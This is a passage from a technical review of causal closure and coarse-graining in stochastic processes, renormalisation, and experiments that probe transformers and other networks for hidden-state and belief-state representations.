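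Combining closed levels also doesn't always give a closed level. Suppose each of two lamps changes state with probability 1/4 at every tick. A hidden switch, set at random for each tick, determines whether the lamps change together or never at the same tick. Each lamp is closed, because its chance of changing is 1/4 whatever the switch setting. The pair isn't closed, because knowing the setting reduces the uncertainty about their next joint state by 0.39 bits, and the setting can't be inferred from the lamps' past behaviour.

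The coarsest closed description that includes both lamps must therefore include the switch. This conflicts with Rosas and colleagues' statement that the closed descriptions form a sublattice of all descriptions, because in a sublattice any two closed descriptions would also be closed when recorded together. It also means that a researcher who tests ten features of a network one at a time and finds each one closed hasn't shown that the ten are closed together.

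Shalizi and Moore also compare levels by how efficiently they can be predicted. They call a coarser level emergent only if it has a larger share than the finer level of state information that is useful for predicting the future. For their cubic centimetre of argon, this share is 0.87 for the internal energy over a millisecond and about 0.5 for the microscopic state over a nanosecond. In the gas of two molecules, the share is 0.25 for the full state but only 0.17 for the number on the left, so this standard example of a closed description would fail the test.

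### What "causal" means here

Rosas and colleagues define causal closure entirely in terms of prediction. They caution that it supports conclusions about interventions only if X includes the whole system or if intervening leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, it is causal only in the sense of Granger causality, in which one variable helps predict another.

*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) states that observational closure doesn't guarantee interventional closure. Suppose the clock at the bus stop gets the time from a central server. The displayed minutes are still closed in ordinary use, but if a technician forces the display to jump from 16 to 40, it will show 17 a minute later, not 41. Adding the server to X doesn't reveal the problem in ordinary data, because the server and the display always agree in that data. Testing for strong lumpability would reveal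 it, since strong lumpability covers every starting state, including those the system never reaches on its own.

The four-state cycle raises a problem even when nothing is missing from X. In the gas, setting the number of molecules on the left gives an experimenter as much control over that number's future as anyone could have. In the cycle, setting the symbol to A doesn't determine whether the state is a or b, so it doesn't determine whether the next symbol will be A or B. Setting it to A twice doesn't help if the experimenter picks a or b at random each time, because two As in a row then no longer show that the state is b.

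The same caution applies to overwriting a feature inside a neural network to see what changes. The edit may create activations that the network never produces by itself, and a closure gap measured in ordinary use doesn't cover those activations.

### Finding closed levels in large systems

Applying the third theorem directly requires the epsilon-machine of the micro-process. A network of 400 on-off neurons has about 10¹²⁰ possible states, too many to estimate its epsilon-machine by counting. For the Hopfield network, Rosas and colleagues derived the closed level from known weights with a specific form, which most trained networks lack. Even when the causal states are known, checking every partition soon becomes impossible, because the number of partitions grows from 52 for five states to about 5 × 10¹³ for twenty.

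Barnett and Seth make the problem manageable by considering only linear models and linear summaries. For each number of dimensions, they search numerically for the summary with the smallest next-tick closure gap, and they call the combined results the system's "emergence portrait". This works even if no summary is exactly closed, but the researcher must decide how small a gap has to be to count as closed. For real data, they suggest that "small" might mean statistically insignificant. Even a large gap is insignificant in a short recording, so under this rule more summaries will appear closed when the researcher has less data.

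## Renormalisation: whether a description survives a change of scale

Physicists often handle very large systems by repeating one small coarse-graining many times instead of searching for the right single large coarse-graining. At each step they remove some detail, work out the rules for what remains, and rescale the result so they can compare it with the original. This method is the renormalisation group, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Very different systems can follow the same rules at large scales, which looks like a promising explanation of why different learners might form the same concepts.

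### Removing every second spin

The simplest example is the Ising magnet on a line, where each spin (+1 or −1) interacts only with its two neighbours. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(KS), where S is the sum of the products of neighbouring spins. The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree. When K = 1, they agree 88% of the time.

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, use this chain to illustrate decimation, which removes every second spin. Suppose a removed spin s sits between a and b. It contributes a factor of e^(Ks(a + b)) to the probability. Adding this up over the two values of s gives 2 cosh 2K if a and b agree, and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between a and b would favour agreement over disagreement by a factor of e^(2K′). It therefore has the same effect as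 the removed spin if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, or equivalently

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66 after one step, then to 0.35 and 0.11. Spins that are far apart in the original chain are nearly independent.

Decimation, which keeps every second spin, is exact for the Ising chain. Read from left to right, the spins form a two-state Markov chain, and taking every second entry of a Markov chain gives another Markov chain. Each step therefore produces another Ising chain with a different K, and the path that K follows is the renormalisation flow.

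### Why two dimensions are harder

On a square grid, an analyst can remove spins in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin has four neighbours, a, b, c and d, and summing over its two values gives 2 cosh(K(a + b + c + d)). This takes three values, depending on whether the neighbours split four to none, three to one or two to two. Couplings between adjacent remaining spins can't reproduce all three on their own.

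Suppose K is 0.441, the critical coupling above which the grid becomes magnetised. After one step, the nearest remaining spins have a coupling of 0.275. Spins on opposite sides of each removed spin have a coupling of 0.137, and all four of its neighbours share a coupling of −0.036. At the next step, some of the spins due for removal interact directly with one another, so the analyst can't remove them one at a time, and couplings of longer range appear. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, make the general point that discarding some of the variables of a simple system usually leaves a complicated distribution.

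The analyst therefore has to truncate, and the result depends on the truncation chosen. Dropping the two new kinds of coupling gives K′ = ¼ ln cosh 4K, which is always smaller than K and so wrongly predicts that the grid never becomes magnetised. Adding the 0.137 to the nearest-neighbour coupling instead gives K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K, which predicts a transition at K = 0.507.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, point out that coarse-graining without truncation is exact under any rule. A good rule keeps the new couplings short-ranged and between few spins, so that dropping the rest causes little error.

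### Fixed points, relevance and universality

A fixed point is a set of parameter values that the step leaves unchanged. For the chain, K = 0 is a fixed point, and every finite coupling flows towards it. In the second truncation of the grid, 0.507 is a fixed point, but nearby couplings flow away from it, and each step multiplies their distance from it by about 1.45. A coupling of 0.50 therefore shrinks towards zero, where the spins are independent, while a coupling of 0.51 grows without limit, so the spins align.

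A parameter is relevant if its distance from the fixed point grows under repeated steps, irrelevant if the distance shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same. For example, Lin and colleagues describe the statistics of an image with parameters y₀ for overall intensity, y₁ for its gradients, y₂ for finer variation, and so on. Replacing each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by 4. After five steps, y₂ has shrunk by a factor of 1,024, so someone who sees only the coarse image can ignore it.

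Models that differ only in irrelevant parameters flow to the same fixed point, which explains universality. Near a critical point, the distance over which spins influence one another grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν), where T is the temperature and T_c is its critical value. For the two-dimensional Ising model, ν is exactly 1 on both square and triangular grids, although their critical temperatures differ. The crude truncation above gives 0.93. In three dimensions, some magnets have the same exponents as fluids at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable.

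### Keeping a form and predicting the future

People use the word "closed" for two different properties. A family of models is closed if it keeps its form under rescaling, while a macro-process is closed if it can be predicted from its own history alone. Decimation doesn't involve time, since it turns one probability distribution over arrangements into another.

Suppose we add time to the chain by picking a random spin at each tick and redrawing it according to its neighbours. With K = 1, the redrawn spin points up with probability 0.98 if both neighbours are up, and 0.5 if they disagree. Someone who records only every second spin can't see the neighbours of the spins they record, and seeing them would improve the forecast. The record is therefore not closed in time, even though the recorded spins form an exact Ising chain at any moment.

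Conversely, the number of gas molecules in the left chamber is closed in time, but the step can't be repeated. For two molecules, the result is a three-state chain, which isn't a smaller gas of the same kind. In the rest of this section, "closed" again refers only to prediction in time.

### Cellular automata, where the dynamics are what gets rescaled

Both properties can hold at once in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change colour by the same rule. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

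Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all of them. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a new rule that exactly predicts the block colours N ticks later from every starting row. This requirement is the commuting diagram for time steps from the previous section, so any solution is a closed description.

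Rule 128, for example, makes a cell black at the next tick only if it and both neighbours are black now. Suppose a pair of cells counts as black only if both cells are black. For a pair to be black two ticks later, all six cells in that pair and the two neighbouring pairs must be black now. The pairs therefore also follow rule 128, with one step for every two ticks of the cells.

Rule 146 is a more interesting case because it produces patterns that look random. If a block of three cells counts as black when all three are black and as white otherwise, the blocks follow the much simpler rule 128. Changing a cell inside a white block can alter the detailed pattern at ever greater distances, but it never affects the block colours as long as that block stays white.

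Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They don't know whether they failed to coarse-grain the other 16 (rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their mirror images and colour reversals) for a deep reason or because the search needed more computing power.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes trivial coarse-grainings. Rule 110, for example, can carry out any computation, so no shortcut can predict everything it does, but it never produces the block 01010 (where 1 is black). If we label that block black and all others white, every block is white after one coarse tick, and the labels obey rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This coarse-graining is valid but tells us nothing about computation.

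The same construction works for any rule that can't produce every block, provided the blocks are large enough. Only 30 of the 256 rules can produce every block, so the other 226 all have a trivial coarse-graining of this kind. The remaining 14 successes are rules that copy one cell or compute whether an odd number of two or three cells are black, in some cases with the colours reversed. The 16 failures are the other rules that can produce every block. Some of the 226, including rule 146, also have useful coarse-grainings, but the total of 240 doesn't show how many.

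Local rules seem unusually easy to coarse-grain. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) report that blocks of two cells were enough for about a third of the elementary rules. A block of two has four possible states, so the comparison is with random four-colour rules, of which only about one in 16 million could be coarse-grained. They suggest that the elementary rules do better because a short program can generate the rule for a large block, so that rule is far from random. They also tested random rules with short descriptions and required the two coarse colours to cover equal numbers of states, which excludes the trick with the missing block. Coarse-graining again became almost certain to succeed as the descriptions got shorter.

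Israeli and Goldenfeld found no case in which a simple elementary rule became a complex one after coarse-graining. The gas record of whether the left chamber was empty did become more complex, but it wasn't closed. Many rules also have several valid coarse-grainings. Like Shalizi and Moore, they conclude that the system determines which descriptions are valid and the observer chooses among them.

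### Choosing features by what they reveal far away

An analyst who doesn't know which coarse-graining to use can try to derive it from the system. Koch-Janusz and Ringel do this by choosing a summary H of a small block to maximise H's mutual information with the rest of the system. They leave out a buffer zone around the block, because otherwise H would mostly capture correlations between close neighbours. Their criterion resembles Wentworth's requirement that a summary should hold the information that matters "far away", and neither criterion refers directly to time.

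They calculate that, for a long block of the Ising chain, keeping one end spin preserves more information about the surroundings than the alternatives they compare. A majority vote of the two end spins preserves half as much, and a majority vote of the whole block preserves almost none. This is consistent with decimation being exact in one dimension.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a neural network to find the summary on the square grid. For a 2 × 2 block, the network gave the four spins equal weight, the rule Kadanoff had proposed. For larger blocks, it gave most weight to the spins at the edge, which interact with spins outside the block. Repeating the step up to four times on a 128 × 128 grid located the critical temperature to within 1% and gave ν = 1.0 ± 0.15.

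A harder test used a grid covered with dominoes, where the quantities that matter at large scales are patterns in how the dominoes are arranged. These patterns behave like the horizontal and vertical parts of an electric field. The network found them without any hint, and it ignored pairs of spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel had added as noise, even though each pair formed a conspicuous pattern. When the network had two outputs, one tracked the vertical field and the other tracked the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields. Together the outputs captured both quantities, but the method did not find a preferred way of dividing them into two features.

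Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, explain why this works. They choose H by the same trade-off that Still and colleagues used to approximate causal states, but with the block's surroundings in place of the future. The parameter β, the inverse of the earlier penalty λ, sets how much a bit of information about the surroundings counts relative to a bit of memory. At a critical value of β, the best summary starts to track one feature, and further features appear at higher values. For systems with short-range interactions that a field theory describes, Gordon and colleagues prove that the first feature is the most relevant quantity in the renormalisation sense when the buffer is large. In a numerical check on a narrow Ising cylinder at the critical point, the first feature was the magnetisation, and it appeared at almost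 exactly the predicted β.

In their formula, a feature's information about the surroundings falls roughly as e^(−4πΔr), where r is the buffer's length divided by the cylinder's circumference. The number Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy, the next most relevant quantity. With r = 1, the factor is about 0.2 for the magnetisation and 0.000003 for the energy. With a gap this large, analysts with very different values of β would keep only the magnetisation in a system like this. A discrete set of natural abstractions needs gaps of this kind.

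### Do deep networks renormalise?

Deep networks seem to do something similar, since early layers respond to fine details such as edges and later layers to larger patterns. Mehta and Schwab claimed an exact correspondence for restricted Boltzmann machines, networks with a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units. Training adjusts the connections so that the network generates data like the examples. In one of Kadanoff's schemes, an analyst similarly couples the original spins to a smaller set of new ones through an adjustable function T, then sums over the original spins.

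Mehta and Schwab prove that if

T = H − E,

where H is the energy function of the data and E that of the network, then the hidden units have exactly the same distribution as Kadanoff's new spins. The proof is correct but takes only a few lines, and it works for any E. A network with badly chosen connections therefore also corresponds to some T, though usually a poor one. The correspondence doesn't show that training finds a T that keeps the large-scale features.

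Their evidence on that point is an experiment in which they trained a stack of these networks, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on samples from a 40 × 40 Ising grid near its critical point. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's blocking. The training included a penalty that pushed connections towards zero, but they didn't give the network any information about which spins were neighbours. The result is suggestive, although they didn't measure a flow of couplings or a critical exponent.

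Lin and colleagues objected that renormalisation has little to do with learning patterns from unlabelled data, because it makes sense only once someone has specified which features matter, usually the large-scale ones. For example, if we want to predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, its temperature is nearly all we need. Without such a purpose, they argued, there is "nothing natural" about the approximation. They also offered a counterexample to the correspondence. Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”* that the counterexample rested on a misunderstanding of Kadanoff's scheme.

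The domino experiment is strong evidence that a network can carry out renormalisation, but that whether it does depends on its training objective. Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a standard Boltzmann machine on the same data, and it used its first hidden units for the noisy spin pairs. Coarse-graining with those units would have discarded the dominoes and kept the noise. This makes sense for a network trained to reproduce its data, because the pairs were the easiest regularity to exploit.

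Later work has mostly made narrower claims. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives equations for how the distribution of a network's signals changes from layer to layer, and calls this "representation group flow", after the renormalisation group. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) proves that training reaches the same end point as renormalisation on the one-dimensional Ising model. But that end point is K = 0, where no interactions remain, so reaching it is a weak test of whether a network extracts useful features.

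In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) replace the change of scale with a change of breadth, expanding a representation to cover a wider range of data. This transformation has a unique fixed point, which they propose as a candidate for a completely abstract representation. In their experiments, networks came closer to the fixed point as depth and breadth of data increased. This is one of the more direct attempts to derive convergence from renormalisation, but two networks could share the fixed point's statistics while their units represented different things.

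Rajpal and Goodman (2026) measure something like universality across networks in *Invariance before structure*. They took a fixed random network of 500 units, trained a ten-number summary of its activity to help predict chaotic motion, and repeated this for 100 settings of the network. Their index is 1 when the summary's match to the true motion is independent of the settings. It rose from 0.78 to 0.96 during training, and most of the rise came well before the summary became better at predicting its own future. But the index still reached about 0.85 when they scrambled the training targets, so networks can become more alike without learning the structure of their task.

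In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme that they hope will establish when someone interpreting a network can safely ignore its fine details. They explicitly don't claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. In physics there is a natural scale, usually distance or energy, and it is clear which parts are close together. In a language model, the scale might be the length of a passage or the strength of a pattern in the activations, and these need not give the same hierarchy. The researchers don't expect there to be a single correct scheme.

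### From universality to shared abstractions

The argument for shared abstractions is that only a few parameters of a system affect its large-scale behaviour. To predict that behaviour, a learner with limited memory has to track those parameters and can ignore the rest, so different learners should end up tracking the same ones.

This assumes that the learners coarse-grain in compatible ways. Take an Ising chain with K = −1, in which neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. Removing every second spin gives K′ = +0.66, so neighbours in the new chain tend to align. Keeping every third spin instead gives K′ = −0.47, so neighbours still tend to point in opposite directions. Both steps are exact, but two learners who used them would disagree about whether neighbouring spins tend to align. Choosing features by their information about distant parts of the system removes some of this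 freedom, but someone still has to decide what counts as distant.

The argument also assumes that fine details stop mattering at larger scales, which is often false for the things people care about. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a page, and a tumour may occupy a few pixels of a scan. Lin and colleagues note that in most machine-learning problems the desired features aren't large-scale properties. The renormalisation group can still work when a system has structure at every scale, as a magnet does at its critical point, but only because that structure is so regular that a few parameters describe how it changes with scale. Text and photographs may lack both this regularity and a clear gap between fast and slow changes.

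Most importantly, universality is agreement between different systems, while the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement between different learners. A magnet and a fluid can have the same critical exponents, so no one could tell them apart from the exponents alone. Human concepts have to distinguish magnets from fluids, and trees from cars. To get from universality to shared concepts, we would need to show that learners also keep the same non-universal details. The standard Boltzmann machine's tendency to pick up noise suggests that which details they keep depends on how they are trained.

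## Experiments on trained networks

To test whether a network's features are closed, a researcher needs to know what process the network is modelling. Many researchers therefore define the process themselves. They generate data from a small hidden Markov model, train a network to predict the data, and then search the network for the Markov model's hidden states.

### Belief states in a small transformer

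In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

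An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters has to work out which state the process is in. The observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. After an A, the probability of state A is 0.85. A second A raises it to 0.97. A B instead lowers it to 0.36 and makes state B the most likely, at 0.59. Each set of three probabilities, called a belief state, is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

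Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, without showing it the hidden states. They examined its residual stream, the list of numbers (here 64) that every layer reads and adds to. A linear probe estimates each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers plus a constant. At the last layer, the probe's estimates reproduced the fractal.

The probe also worked on sequences that Shai and colleagues hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fractal collapsed to a point, so fitting the probe doesn't by itself produce the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually over training.

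One drawback of Mess3 as a test is that accurate next-letter probabilities are enough to work out the belief state. The probability that the next letter is A, for example, equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A. Shai and colleagues therefore also used the repeating triples described earlier, in which two random bits determine a third. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before and after the first bit, but an observer who confused these two positions would later mispredict the third bit.

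This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched the distances between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later bits, as the theory of causal states requires of an optimal predictor. The probe needed the activations of all four layers together, since the last layer can discard whatever doesn't affect the next bit.

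Shai and colleagues don't show that the network uses these representations to update its predictions. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear representation, since a transformer written by hand solves the triples perfectly without one.

### How attention approximates the update

The observer updates the belief state one letter at a time, but a transformer layer processes the whole sequence at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer handles this difference on Mess3.

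Attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier positions, adds up a separate correction for each letter. Each correction is how much that letter alone would change the probabilities of the present hidden states. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability x, the correction for a letter n ticks back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. The factor 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the hidden chain, and the trained network's attention weights shrank with distance at almost exactly this rate.

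Suppose x is 0.15 and each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6. The probability of state A then changes as follows:

| Letters seen | Sum of separate corrections | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A long run of As | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum gives too much confidence because it counts each A as independent evidence, even though the first A makes the second more likely. The other part of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then turns these sums into nearly correct beliefs.

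With the more informative letters that Shai and colleagues used, two As would give state A a "probability" of 1.29. This may help explain why the sum matched the attention output less well when Piotrowski and colleagues made the letters much more informative.

The theory also predicts when one attention head (a unit that computes one set of attention weights) isn't enough. If x is above 1/3, the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay put, so observing an A is evidence for state A now but against it one tick later. The correction must therefore change sign at each step back, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did worse on such processes. In networks with two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

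In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found an even simpler method in another one-layer transformer. A weighted sum of the last eight observations nearly reproduced what the network had learned, and extending the window beyond about six observations added little. A probe might therefore recover a good estimate of the belief state from a network that keeps only a short list of recent symbols.

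### Belief states and coarse descriptions

Belief states keep every distinction that matters for predicting the data, so they are a poor guide to which coarser descriptions have a special role in a network. The probability of a block of hidden states is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If a linear probe can recover the full belief state, another linear probe can therefore recover the probability of any block, whether or not the partition is lumpable. Finding a coarse variable this way is no evidence that it has a special role in the network.

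Belief states help explain why a learner may need detail even when the world has a simple closed level. In Mess3, "state A or not" is strongly lumpable, because the other two states are equally likely to move to A. But an observer can't keep track of whether the state is A by remembering only the probability of state A. Suppose this probability is 0.5 and the next letter is a B. The probability of state A falls to 0.08 if the observer had put the other 0.5 on state B, but only to 0.31 if the observer had put it on state C. So a researcher who finds states B and C represented separately can't conclude that the learner has missed the closed level.

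A more direct test varies how much coarse structure there is in the process that generates the data. *Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions*, a 2025 workshop paper, does this with an adjustable hidden Markov model. It reports that a transformer's representations and dynamics change systematically as the structure varies, and calls this preliminary evidence that exposure to macro-structured processes drives the emergence of abstractions. However, in any such design, changing the process also changes the optimal belief states, so a good predictor's representations would change even if it had no bias toward the coarse level.

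### What an untrained network already contains

A network with random weights is an important control for all these experiments. Abdullah X (2026) added this control in a revised study, reported in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, that replaces his earlier results. He trained two-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six symbols. These hidden Markov models shared the same transition matrix, but their hidden states were easy, moderately hard or very hard to infer from the symbols. He trained five networks at each level of difficulty, for a total of 15.

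Abdullah X sorted each network's activations into four clusters and matched the clusters to the hidden states. On new sequences, he counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another and compared the resulting transition matrix with the true one. The table gives the average error per row in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with zero for a perfect match:

| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
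|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained network, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

At the easy level, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one, and the difference is within the range of chance. The easy result therefore isn't clear evidence that training taught the network the hidden dynamics, even though the trained network beat the shuffled and random labels. Training clearly helped only at the medium level.

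Random weights scramble the input symbols but don't erase them, and at the easy level three of the four states each emit one symbol more than 70% of the time. Activations that reflect recent symbols will therefore also reflect the hidden state.

The same caution applies to linear probes for belief states. They reached an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 at the three difficulty levels, but probes on untrained networks were about as accurate. Probes that used only the last four symbols were about as accurate at the easiest level and much more accurate at the medium and hard levels.

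A high probe score therefore shows that the belief state is available in the activations, but not that the network learned to compute it. A shuffled-label control doesn't show learning either, because even on an untrained network, a probe does better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. Shai and colleagues have better evidence. Their probe's error fell over training, so the network learned the fine detail of the fractal, even if a rough version might have been available from the start.

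Abdullah X stopped training once a network came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the optimal predictor. With the symbol probabilities he used for the hard level, a predictor that ignored the sequence and always predicted each symbol with its long-run frequency would already be within 0.019 nats. The networks trained on that level may have learned almost nothing from context, so their failure to recover the hidden states is weak evidence about what a well-trained network would do.

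### Changing the state to see what happens

Abdullah X also changed the activations to see whether the recovered states affected the networks' predictions. In the swap test, he replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. In the forcing test, he replaced it with the average activation for a chosen state and measured the remaining error relative to the symbol probabilities for that state. All figures are in nats:

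| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap within the same recovered state | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Swap between different recovered states | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| No forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Forcing with the right state's average | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Forcing with a wrong state's average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

At the easy and medium levels, forcing the right state moved the prediction towards its target, but forcing a wrong one didn't. At the hard level, the choice of state hardly mattered.

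These results are better evidence that the networks use the information than a probe would be. The swaps are less convincing than the forcing, because activations in the same cluster are close together by construction. Even if the clusters were arbitrary, swapping an activation for a near neighbour should change the output less than swapping it for a distant one. A fairer comparison would use swaps of equal distance within and between clusters.

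Even at the easy level, the recovered states don't quite form a Markov chain. Knowing the present state reduced uncertainty about the next state by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the previous state reduced it by another 0.011. The second reduction measures memory in the sequence of states, which differs from closure, as the coin machine showed.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

These processes are far simpler than language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used more realistic data while keeping a known hidden variable. He had a language model, Gemma-2-2B, write ordinary text while he pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 or moved to one of its two neighbours.

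He then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text. Because he knew the ring and could compute the writer's token probabilities under each direction, he could calculate the belief state of an ideal observer. A linear probe on the new network predicted this belief state with an R² of 0.49. The probe correctly identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

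As a control, a second network was trained on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. This text had no ring, but the probe on the second network still reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the first network's score therefore came from distinguishing the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 can be credited to information about which changes were likely.

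Jerpelea found clearer evidence of the ring in the average activation for each direction. When he plotted the eight averages in two dimensions, they formed a ring in the right order. However, activations just after a change of direction may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour of the new one, and these traces alone could produce a ring. He therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens from before the first change in each document.

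The ring then disappeared from the two main dimensions, but he found it in another plane, where a circular pattern explained 38% of the variation among the averages. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring. For the control networks, the fit of the true order was about average.

This method could also test closure directly. Merging opposite points on Jerpelea's ring gives a strongly lumpable partition with four blocks. Cutting the ring into two halves gives a partition that isn't strongly lumpable, because only the directions next to a cut can lead into the other half. Researchers could check whether networks represent the opposite-point partition more distinctly than other four-block partitions.

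### Closure while a network learns

In all these experiments, the weights stay fixed while the researcher studies the activations. But training is also a process, with the weights as the micro-state, and one can ask whether a few coarse quantities predict how training will go.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, start with a network of just two weights, a and w, whose output is u = aw. Suppose the target output is 2. Gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest, changes the output at the rate

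du/dt = (a² + w²)(2 − u).

Networks with weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) both output 1, but during training the first network's output rises at a rate of 2 and the second's at 4.25. The output alone therefore isn't closed, and two networks that behave identically now can differ after the same training.

Adding K = a² + w² closes the description, since u and K together determine how both will change. But this replaces the two weights with two other numbers, so it compresses nothing. The exception is when the weights start out equal and positive. They then stay equal, so K is always 2u and u alone determines how it will change. As with weak lumpability, whether u alone is enough depends on where the process starts.

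Larger networks can allow real compression. Wang and colleagues train a network of 240 neurons, each with an input weight w, a bias b and an output weight a, making 720 parameters. A neuron is either on or off for each of three training inputs. All neurons with the same on-off pattern follow the same rules:

da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa,

where p and q depend only on the network's current errors. The product aw then changes at the rate p(a² + w²) + qwb, which contains only other products of two parameters. Averaging such products over the neurons in a group gives five numbers whose changes depend only on the five numbers and the errors, and the errors can be calculated from the averages. With three groups, 15 numbers predicted the outputs to within about 10⁻¹³.

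This closure is exact only while no neuron switches on or off for a training input, and the 15 numbers predict the outputs for only three inputs. For a broad class of these networks, Wang and colleagues prove that any smooth description of the output for every possible input needs at least two numbers per neuron, or 480 here, compared with the original 720.

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) generalizes this dependence on the question. It starts with the outputs of interest and repeatedly adds whatever is needed to predict them one training step further ahead. The result is the smallest closed description that includes those outputs, though it may still be large. Partition refinement similarly gives the coarsest lumpable partition that keeps a chosen distinction.

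### A training objective that rewards closure

Most of the networks above learned to predict symbols, but a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict its own features. An encoder turns each observation into a short list of numbers, and a predictor uses the current list to predict the next one. A penalty stops the encoder from giving every observation the same list.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) prove in *Predictive Closure* that, among all sets of features with a fixed entropy, ideal training picks the set whose present values give the most information about its next values. This is the same as minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the uncertainty about the next features that would remain even if the whole present observation were known. The second is the lumping gap, which they call predictive leakage.

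This objective avoids the two useless descriptions that pass every closure test. The fixed entropy rules out constant labels, and the first term penalises pure noise. But it doesn't always select a closed description. In the first three-state chain of the section on exact lumpability, the current label predicted the next one better under the partition {a}, {b, c} than under the lumpable partition {a, b}, {c}. Both partitions have an entropy of 0.81 bits, so an ideal JEPA restricted to these two would learn the first, which isn't closed.

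Levy and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that changes at random. Nobody can predict its next colour, but its present colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will set off. Leaving out the light would increase the leakage, so a network that represents the cyclist may represent the light as well. Earlier accounts implied that a JEPA would not represent the light, because its next colour is unpredictable.

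The experiments used simple image sequences and encoders too small to hold every feature. An unpredictable feature became easier to recover from the encoder's output as the feature became more useful for predicting others. Making one set of features more predictable could also cause the encoder to drop a competing set that hadn't changed. Whether a network learns a feature can therefore depend on the network's capacity and the other features present, as well as on the feature itself.

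### Measuring closure in large language models

The experiments with known hidden states involve only a few such states. For ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states or the optimal beliefs, so closure of a language model's features with respect to the world is very hard to measure. The model's own dynamics are easier to study because researchers can record all its activations.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) made a direct attempt in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*. They used a JEPA-style method to compress a middle layer's activations for all the text so far into 128 numbers. They did this for GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters, and the much smaller Pythia-160M, on mathematical problems and children's stories.

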